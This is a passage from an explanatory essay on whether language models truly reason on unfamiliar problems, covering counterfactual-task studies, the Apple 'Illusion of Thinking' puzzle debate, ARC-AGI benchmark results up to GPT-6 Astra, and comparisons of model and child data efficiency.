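*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested whether models could do familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules. In ordinary arithmetic, for instance, 15 + 27 is 42, but in base 9, where you carry at nine instead of ten, it is 43. The method is the same, but far fewer texts show addition in base 9. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the study covered 11 tasks and tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2.

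The models usually did better than chance under the changed rules, so they had some general grasp of the tasks. But they did much worse than under the normal rules, even though separate checks showed that GPT-4 usually understood what had changed. Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9, so worse performance does not prove that a model has not learned the rule. None of the three models was a reasoning model, so the gap may be quite different today.

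In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and four co-authors compared common and rare cases that followed the same rules. They predicted that models would do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. Decoding a simple cipher is one such task. If every letter is moved one place along the alphabet, "cat" becomes "dbu", and nonsense is as easy to decode as a sentence. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

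Bayes' rule, which combines new evidence with how common each possibility is, can explain the gap. Suppose the coded letters favor a rare word over a similar common one by 19 to 1, but the common word appears 100 times as often in text. The common word is then about 5 times as likely as the rare one. Favoring common words helps with messy input, since people usually write likely sentences, but it causes errors when the message is an unlikely one.

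McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, and training for reasoning had narrowed the gap between common and rare cases. But o1 was still more accurate on likely text and common versions of tasks, and it wrote less reasoning to solve them.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

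The best-known recent study in this debate is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the basic rules.

| Puzzle | Goal | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
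| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a strip with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into given stacks | Grows in proportion to n |

Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and a program checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' scores began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks.

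As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. They also went wrong early. Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, and the first wrong move typically came at about move 40. Giving the models a step-by-step algorithm didn't help in Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five-disk towers, which take 31 moves, almost perfectly, yet failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

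In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus took the study as new support for his long-standing argument about unfamiliar problems. He called it "truly embarrassing" that language models could not reliably solve a puzzle that an AI program had solved in 1957. He conceded that many people also fail the puzzle with eight disks, but argued that people invented computers to get past such limits, and that general AI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. This is a reasonable standard for AI, but it doesn't explain why the models fail.

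Tower of Hanoi is also an odd example of an unfamiliar problem. Marcus himself notes that code that solves it is all over the web, though the models' training data may rarely have included a complete list of 255 moves. River Crossing fits his argument better, because a model failed a short version of it but could solve a longer, more familiar puzzle.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Later that month, Lawsen (2025) replied to the Apple study in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. He estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At that rate, the 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

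The token limit cannot explain the failures at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen argued that models often stop early, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would explain an unfinished list but not an error at move 40.

His other main objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, yet the study had counted these puzzles as failures by the models. Shojaee and colleagues also removed these puzzles, but pointed out that the models were already mostly failing at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved.

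Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. The model reliably got 100 pairs across the river in a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. In Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, so no single answer was long, but the model still began to struggle at around eight disks. They ran each size only ten times, but the result suggests that the output limit was at most part of the problem.

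Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They were usually right, though he ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and compared using them to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. A model that can write the program has the general rule, whether it worked the rule out or remembered it, but carrying out that rule by hand for hundreds of moves is a separate skill.

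### Is a longer puzzle a harder one?

To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then put the others back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes one move, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1.

In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves but makes no single move harder. You can solve the puzzle by moving the smallest disk every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only legal move with another disk on the turns in between. In Blocks World the solution is much shorter, but the number of possible moves grows with the square of the number of blocks, as Lawsen points out. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) likewise argues that how well a model can learn a puzzle depends on the length of the solution, the number of possible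 moves, and how local their effects are.

A model that makes a mistake on 1% of moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle would solve it with five disks 73% of the time, with seven disks 28% of the time and with eight disks 8% of the time. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model is equally accurate on every move. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) treats sudden collapse as a sign that a model isn't really reasoning, but the paper's own formula for the puzzle predicts one for any model that makes occasional mistakes.

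A constant error rate does not fit perfectly either. Marcus reports that Claude solved the puzzle less than 80% of the time with seven disks and almost never with eight. If it had succeeded 80% of the time with seven, a constant error rate would mean 64% success with eight.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for the steeper fall. Language models use a mechanism called attention to pick out which earlier parts of the text matter for the next token. In a long, repetitive text, small errors in attention can push in the same direction and add up until the model picks a wrong token. They derive a formula with two adjustable numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for roughly how many ways there are to go wrong. If q is 2, it becomes:

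accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

Here c is the length of the task. If a model solves seven disks 80% of the time, this formula gives nearly 100% for five disks, 33% for eight and 9% for nine, and a larger q makes the fall steeper. Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with eight repetitive tasks and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. The good fits show that accumulated errors alone can make a model seem to stop reasoning when tasks reach a certain size.

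Models have also become better at long, repetitive work. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a simple task models could carry out in one response. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The system gave each move to a separate model call and used voting to catch errors. The models could handle the individual moves, even though a single model had failed on towers with far fewer disks.

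### A new puzzle for newer models

Koplow and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on randomly generated problems that are very unlikely to be in any training data. Each problem has a hidden rule that turns a row of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. The rule has many terms, and which ones are on depends on the row. A term that is on counts if three particular digits in the row are all 1, and the result is 1 if an odd number of terms count.

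The model is given the first terms of the rule and 32 example rows with their results. It has to find the three digits in the next term from 220 possibilities. It can do this by working out what the known terms contribute to each row, removing that from the result, and finding the three digits that explain what is left.

| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
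|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Koplow and colleagues describe the models' failures without tools as a collapse of out-of-distribution reasoning. But the models wrote programs that solved the problem, so they could evidently work out a method for an unfamiliar problem. With 127 known terms and 32 rows, doing the same work without tools takes up to about 4,000 small checks, and a few mistakes can make the answer wrong.

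A further experiment with two small models supports this reading. After each model had solved a step by writing and running a program, Koplow and colleagues left the program in view but stopped the model from running code. On the next step, both models got fewer than 1% right. Like Apple's test with the algorithm, this result shows that models can carry out a correct method badly even when it is in front of them. It gives little support to Marcus's claim about unfamiliar problems.

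### What do new proofs show?

In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in a finite time. The proof settles one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous questions in mathematics. Nobody had written such a proof before, so the model could not have reproduced it from its training data. Koplow and colleagues cite it as a sign that reasoning models have some ability to go beyond that data.

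SCAN tested networks on new combinations of known parts, and critics took the networks' failures as evidence that they could not generalize. A defender of the diagnosis could argue that the proof stays within the training distribution because it combines known techniques. But if "jump twice" counted as outside the training distribution in 2017, it is hard to see why a new proof would not in 2026.

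One proof does not show how often a model succeeds on unfamiliar problems, since a checker can discard any number of failed attempts. Developers also have more automatically gradable problems in mathematics and programming than in other fields, so models get far more training in them. Their success could come from that training and not carry over to other fields.

The evidence on how far skills transfer is mixed. Fu and Liu cite studies in which training on one kind of mathematics, such as geometry, improved performance on another, such as algebra, though these fields are closely related. Utsho and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, and found that models that did better on one kind did not reliably do better on others. That fits Marcus's view, although the puzzles also differ in length and in the number of choices at each move.

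Models' abilities were still uneven in late 2026. In its November update, METR reported that some abilities were growing exponentially, but that none of the AI tests that models designed were useful to its staff. You would expect a gap like this if skill came mainly from practice in each field. But a model designing a test has no quick way to find out that an attempt has failed, which could produce the same gap even if its skills transferred well. A better experiment would leave one easily checked field out of training and test the model on it, but only a developer could do that with a frontier model.

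## What have the ARC puzzles shown since 2019?

Outsiders can write new problems and keep them secret, though they can't keep a subject out of a frontier model's training. François Chollet has done this since 2019 with ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a series of puzzles that people can solve without training and that AI systems could at first barely solve. Leading models now do well on all three versions. They took about five years to do so on the first, about one year on the second and about six months on the third.

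### Why Chollet measures learning instead of skill

Chollet introduced the puzzles in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can raise a program's skill by training it on more data. Suppose two students both get 90% in an exam, one after ten practice questions and the other after 10,000. They are equally skilled, but the first is the better learner. In the same way, a program that beats the best Go players may have practiced on far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it already knows, how much experience it gets and how difficult the new tasks are.

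An ARC puzzle shows the solver only a few pairs of colored grids, and in each pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. In one puzzle, the first grid in each pair has green lines on a black background, and some of the lines form closed loops. The second grid is the same except that every cell inside a loop is yellow. The solver then gets a new grid of green lines and has to produce the whole yellow-filled version without being told to fill the loops.

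This puzzle requires only the idea that a shape has an inside and an outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a program trained on a million loop-filling puzzles would have no advantage on the next puzzle, which might involve symmetry or counting.

### ARC-AGI-1: more data was not enough

The winning program in the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. It searched through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper on the latest version of the puzzles.

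Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet's figures, quoted in Willison (2024). *ARC-AGI-2*, a paper on the second version of the puzzles, reports that the best score by any system had reached only about 34% by early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold since 2020. Even GPT-4.5, a very large non-reasoning model from 2025, scored only about 10%, compared with more than 95% for people, according to The Decoder.

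Scores rose once systems began to adapt to each puzzle during the test. In 2024, a contest entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on each puzzle's examples before it answers. Such training can be cheap. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that learned from scratch in an hour and a half, from only about 1,000 puzzles, and solved 44% of a public test set.

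Reasoning models adapt without changing their weights. They can write down a possible rule, try it on the examples, and look for another if it fails. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the organizers' $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. It had trained on the public puzzles but not on the test puzzles. Chollet wrote that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models".

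The results partly support Chollet's 2017 argument that networks cope only with inputs close to their training examples. For four years, larger models trained on more text barely improved on his puzzles. But o3 is also a deep learning system, and it overcame much of this weakness because its developers used the network differently. The weakness came from how developers trained and used networks up to 2024.

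### ARC-AGI-2: can developers buy this skill too?

The second version of ARC came out in March 2025. It kept the grids but made the rules more complicated, so a solver might have to apply several in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, up from 30. eWeek reports that a human panel averaged 60% at a cost of $17 per puzzle, while OpenAI's o1-pro got 1% at $200 per puzzle. The version of o3 that OpenAI released that April scored no more than 3%.

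*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% at about 20 cents per puzzle. By December 2025, the top scores outside the contest had reached 40% to 50%. By March 2026, The Decoder described the first two versions of ARC as effectively saturated, meaning that the best systems scored too close to the maximum to be distinguished. The contest entries, which have to run offline, caught up later that year. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% and the best scored 91.25% in results released on 4 December 2026.

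In a Fast Company interview excerpted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet attributes much of the rise to "preemptive brute forcing". Developers try to guess every possible puzzle in advance. They can have a model invent puzzles and solve them, use a program to check the solutions, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. The hidden puzzles then resemble some that the model has already practiced on. By Chollet's own definition, skill gained through this much training isn't evidence of intelligence.

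*ARC-AGI-3* offers one piece of evidence that this happened. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received the grids as plain numbers, but in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC's own files assign those colors to those numbers, and the prompt didn't mention them. The model had evidently seen ARC material in training. However, it could have learned the color code from the public puzzles and the many web pages about them, so the color names don't show that Google trained it on millions of invented puzzles.

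### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third version, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small computer games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by experimenting. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

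To stop developers from buying this skill, the organizers published only 25 of the games and deliberately made the other 110 harder and different in kind. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. They also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

A player's score depends on how few actions it takes. If people need h actions to complete a level and the AI takes a, then:

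level score = (h/a)²

If people need 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the AI scores (10/100)², or 1%. Without the squaring it would score 10%, which the organizers considered too generous for blind trial and error. In official tests, this AI would score nothing, because the organizers stop a run once it has used five times the human number of actions. They also cap the ratio of human to AI actions, h/a, at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut can't make up for many poor levels.

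Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the fifth is worth 5/15. An agent that completed only the first level of every such game, taking four times as many actions as people, would score (1/4)² × 1/15, or about 0.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.5%. The launch scores therefore show that the models rarely got past the easiest levels or took far more actions than people to do so, but not that they could do nothing.

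### How well do people do?

The organizers paid nearly 500 members of the public to play candidate games at a test center in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once, and the organizers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

The organizers' statement that humans score 100% means that at least two people finished each game. A typical player does much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

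At first, the human baseline for each level was the second-best player's action count. In April 2026 the organizers replaced this with the median among players who completed the level, after finding a level where an early, uninformed choice could make the lowest count impossible to achieve. The median excludes players who got stuck, so on the hardest levels it describes the better players. The organizers also raised the maximum score for each level from 1 to 1.15, so that a strong player could make up for one weak level. Together the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

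### GPT-6 Astra

In May 2026, the leading models still scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By late July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 later scored 30.2%, the best result before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Astra scored 62.7% in the same standard harness and 99.9% in a second one, which the organizers call the Provider Adapter.

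ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Standard harness: cost to nearest $100 | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost to nearest $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,100 | 98.6% | $17,300 |
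| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,300 | 98.4% | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,700 | 99.9% | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,100 | 98.4% | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,200 | 98.0% | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,800 | 96.7% | $23,500 |

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the organizers, who had expected AI to remain less efficient than people because a model that could finish a game might still need far more experimenting than a person. They found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to grasp it and then play about as efficiently as people.

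Astra also kept unusually precise notes. In one game it recorded its position, what it was carrying, and which way it faced as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbols, called such notes "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

### Why are there two scores?

The two harnesses differ in how much the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

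OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the reasoning from turn to turn and the other to summarize old material instead of deleting it. With these changes, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. The Provider Adapter gives Astra the same two features.

Memory may also explain why the table shows Astra doing better in the standard harness with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). The harness keeps whatever a model writes in its visible reply, so a model that can't reason privately may do more of its thinking in the reply, where it can reread it later.

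The standard harness compares models from different companies using the same simple interface, and each model must choose what to write down. The organizers believe that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model plays when it uses the memory features its developer built.

The Provider Adapter score is better evidence of whether models fail at unfamiliar problems, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move could fail at familiar ones too. The human players could remember their plans between moves. The adapter's features also aren't specific to these games, whereas some other harnesses included strategies people had designed for the games. One such harness, built by Duke University researchers, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but left it at 0%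 on another.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that TNW's own launch coverage did this, and gives Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8% as the fair comparison. When both models had memory, the closest comparison is Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 38.3%, although Sol's score came from the easier public games. Astra improved greatly on Sol in both comparisons, but part of the gap between people and earlier models came from the harness.

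### What passing the test leaves open

Action efficiency covers only part of Chollet's definition of intelligence. It accounts for a player's experience within the game, but not for the data used to train a model beforehand or for computing costs. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test, whereas the organizers paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

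OpenAI may also have taught Astra this skill by training it on large numbers of invented games, though outsiders can't check. Chollet expected developers to take this approach to the third version, as he thinks they did with the second, though he said it would be harder and more expensive. But the hidden games differ from the public ones and from each other, so such training would have had to teach Astra a fairly general way of working out new games, which is hard to call mere memorization.

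For games of this kind, Astra's result is strong evidence against the claim that models fail whenever a problem is unfamiliar, but it is weaker evidence about problems outside games. The organizers point out that the same action always has the same effect in these games and that each level has a definite goal. A player also finds out immediately when it has completed a level.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI said that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". The organizers called the result a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. When they launched the games, they had already said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

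Before Astra, someone in the forum thread had predicted that language models would soon do well on the third version, and that Chollet would then accuse companies of gaming the test and release a fourth. The organizers are indeed working on new tests, including tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. But Chollet responded to Astra by bringing forward his forecast for AGI. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he said progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted.

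## Do models still need far more data than people?

Counting GPT-6 Astra's actions in the ARC games leaves out the data OpenAI used to train it. Models still learn far less from each word of training than people do from each word they hear or read. The gap is much smaller, and sometimes absent, when a trained model learns a new task from material in its context.

### How large is the gap?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to roughly 200 million words. He says frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would see 50,000 tokens for each word the person takes in, and one trained on 200 trillion would see a million.

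The amounts of data that people and models learn from are both uncertain. Frank (2023) estimated in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* that a 20-year-old who grew up around little speech and did not read would have encountered about 30 million words, and a keen reader about 400 million. Leading companies rarely publish the size of their training sets, but some developers of open models do. A 2026 post on LessWrong lists 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout.

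| Words by age 20 | Ratio at 15 trillion tokens | At 40 trillion | At 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 500,000 | 1.3 million | 3.3 million |
| 200 million | 75,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| 400 million | 37,500 | 100,000 | 250,000 |

A token is about three quarters of a word on average, so counting words for both models and people would lower every ratio by about a quarter. The estimates differ by a factor of almost 90, but in all of them models use far more data than people do.

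The ratio does not measure sample efficiency, though, because the two learners end up with different skills. A frontier model can answer questions about law, medicine and chemistry in dozens of languages, and nobody learns all that from 200 million words. The model needs some of the extra text to learn this wider range of skills. For a fairer test, researchers train a model on about as many words as a child gets and see what it learns.

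### Models trained on a child's share of words

In the BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, researchers train the best language model they can on at most 10 million or 100 million words. One of its main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

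*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that GPT-BERT, the best entry it reviewed, scored 81% on basic grammar after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and their combined judgments score 96%. A model trained on about as many words as a person encounters therefore comes fairly close to people on basic grammar.

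The contest's rules make the models look somewhat more data-efficient than they are. Entrants may train a model on the same text several times, and ten passes over 100 million words add up to a billion words of training. A third of GPT-BERT's training text also came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger language model, and only about a fifth of the total was transcribed speech.

Models of this size also lack in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) considered testing the entries with prompts but concluded that 100 million words were too few for in-context learning to develop reliably. They cite earlier work in which the parts of the network it depends on appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Frank estimates that a five-year-old has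 heard at most about 60 million words, yet a child that age can learn a new board game from an explanation.

The gap is wider for rarer points of grammar. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) tested four rules of English that children master even though they seldom hear a sentence that would exclude other possible rules. One concerns words such as "herself". In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the last word must match the girl, so "himself" would be wrong even though the sentence also mentions a boy.

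On this rule, the scores of GPT-2-style models rose from 53% when trained on 10 million words to 62% on 50 million and 73% on 100 million. In an earlier study, children's scores rose from about 58% at age four to 89% at age six. Yang and colleagues say the models plateau near 75%. The models' scores were still rising at 100 million words, but the original GPT-2, trained on dozens of times more text, reached only 78%. GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every part of the test, so current models have learned the rule, but from vastly more text than a child gets.

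The comparison with children is loose because researchers tested children by having them act out or produce sentences, but tested the models by comparing probabilities. The models' scores also varied greatly between grammatical rules. Models trained on 100 million words scored 92% on when "want to" can become "wanna", but only 52%, close to guessing, on forming questions from complicated sentences.

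### What children's own recordings show

Contest organizers choose a mixture of texts to approximate the language a child encounters. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) used speech recorded by cameras that young children in 20 English-speaking families wore at home. They trained a separate model on each family's transcripts, and others on mixtures.

On a simple grammar test where guessing scores 50%, one type of model averaged 55% when trained on speech from a single family and reached 67% when trained on speech from all 20 families. It stayed at about 50% throughout on tests of world knowledge and of whether a new kind of thing shares its category's properties. Results varied widely between families. The amount of speech explained only part of the difference, and the variety of the language and how parents and children took turns also mattered.

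All 20 families together supplied only 2.8 million tokens, which a child in a talkative home hears in about three months. The failures on world knowledge are therefore weak evidence about what a model could learn from a whole childhood. The models were also trained only on the transcripts, not the videos, so they lacked the evidence a child gets from hearing "cup" while holding one.

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, asked how learning changes as experience builds up. He used repeated vocabulary checklists that parents had filled in for 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, and fitted a curve in which:

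odds that a child says a given word ∝ tᵏ

Here t is the child's age, which stands in for the speech heard so far. If k is 1, every hour of speech adds the same amount of evidence; if k is larger, later hours add more. Frank's estimates for the five groups of children ran from 10.6 to 13.3.

If a child has a 50% chance of saying a word at 20 months, the chance at 22 months would be 52% with k at 1 and 73% with k at 10.6. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo.

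GPT-2 models trained on between half a million and 24 million words of speech to children showed no such acceleration, and their values of k clustered around 1. This difference may help explain why children need so little data, but it does not establish that experience itself causes their speed-up, because children's memory and processing also mature as they grow, and parents' checklists partly measure how well a child can pronounce words. Frank also notes that models start learning from a few examples once they have trained on vastly more text. His result covers small models trained on child-scale data, which have not yet developed that ability.

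### Training, adapting and learning on the spot

Arguments about how much data models need often mix up the data needed to train a model from scratch, the data needed to add a skill to a trained model, and the experience a trained model needs within a new task.

The data gap between models and people is largest when models are trained from scratch, but developers can narrow it. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a billion weights on 40 billion tokens of questions and answers. It rivaled open models two to seven times its size that had been trained on 100 to 900 times as many tokens. It scored 61% on the MMLU exam and 85% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic.

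The new network design accounted for only part of this. On MMLU, a standard network trained on the same material in the usual way scored 41%. Training it to predict only the answers and letting it read each question as a whole raised that to 53%, and the new design added the other eight points. Questions and answers resemble exams more than ordinary web pages do, so the method may save less data on other skills. And 40 billion tokens is still about 200 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

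Models probably also need far more data than people to learn a new skill, though nobody has measured this gap well. Patel points to companies that hire hundreds of experts per skill to write sample work and marking guides, including specialists in formatting Word documents. He contrasts this with how educated people learn: "You don't need 100 different professors to learn a new programming language." During reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, a model may try one task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice.

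Job advertisements and spending on data show what developers buy, but not the smallest amount of data a model could learn from. A company selling one model to millions of customers also wants it to handle far more variations of a task than any single employee encounters. A fair test would give a trained model and an educated adult the same short course in an unfamiliar skill, then compare how well they learned it.

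Marcus complained in 2018 that deep learning needed thousands of examples where a person could learn from a definition. That is no longer true of a trained model with the definition in its prompt. Within a single task, a frontier model can often use a new notation after one example, or unfamiliar software after reading the manual once. But this learning does not change the weights, so the model loses it when the task ends unless the software running it saves notes or the developer trains on the material. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes learning in context as much more efficient than training, though still with "some pretty big weaknesses".

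### Is the comparison fair?

The LessWrong post argues that most of the apparent gap comes from comparing a person who brings a lifetime of knowledge to a task with a network that starts from nothing. It cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognize ladders, keys and monsters. People's time to finish rose from under two minutes to over 20, because they could no longer use much of what they already knew.

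Some of that knowledge may come from evolution, which could have done the equivalent of training before birth. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold it. Its roughly 3 billion letters, at two bits each, would fit in less than a gigabyte, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Evolution cannot have passed on a trained network of that size. It could have passed on a better way of learning, including drives such as curiosity, and these take far less space to describe. That would help explain why people learn efficiently, but it would also mean current training methods lack something.

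Children also see, hear and touch the world. By the LessWrong post's estimate, a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as the largest open text collections contain, so on that measure the child has had more data than the model. Byrnes answers that vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data, yet people born blind are just as intelligent as anyone else. This is a strong reply, because blind children learn to talk and reason with only a small fraction of that data.

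The brain's size may matter more. The brain has 100 to 150 trillion connections between cells, while the largest models have perhaps 5 to 10 trillion weights, and larger networks learn more from the same data. Tesla's current onboard computer can hold roughly 32 billion weights, several thousand times fewer than the brain has connections. That may be one reason a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours while self-driving cars need millions of miles.

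Patel used a formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study to work out how much data greater size could save:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of weights and D is its number of training tokens. E is error that no model can avoid, and the other two terms are the penalties for having too few weights and too little data. If a developer has divided a fixed computing budget in the best way, the size penalty is β/α times the data penalty. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so its data penalty can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the total error. It then needs less data by a factor of:

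(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

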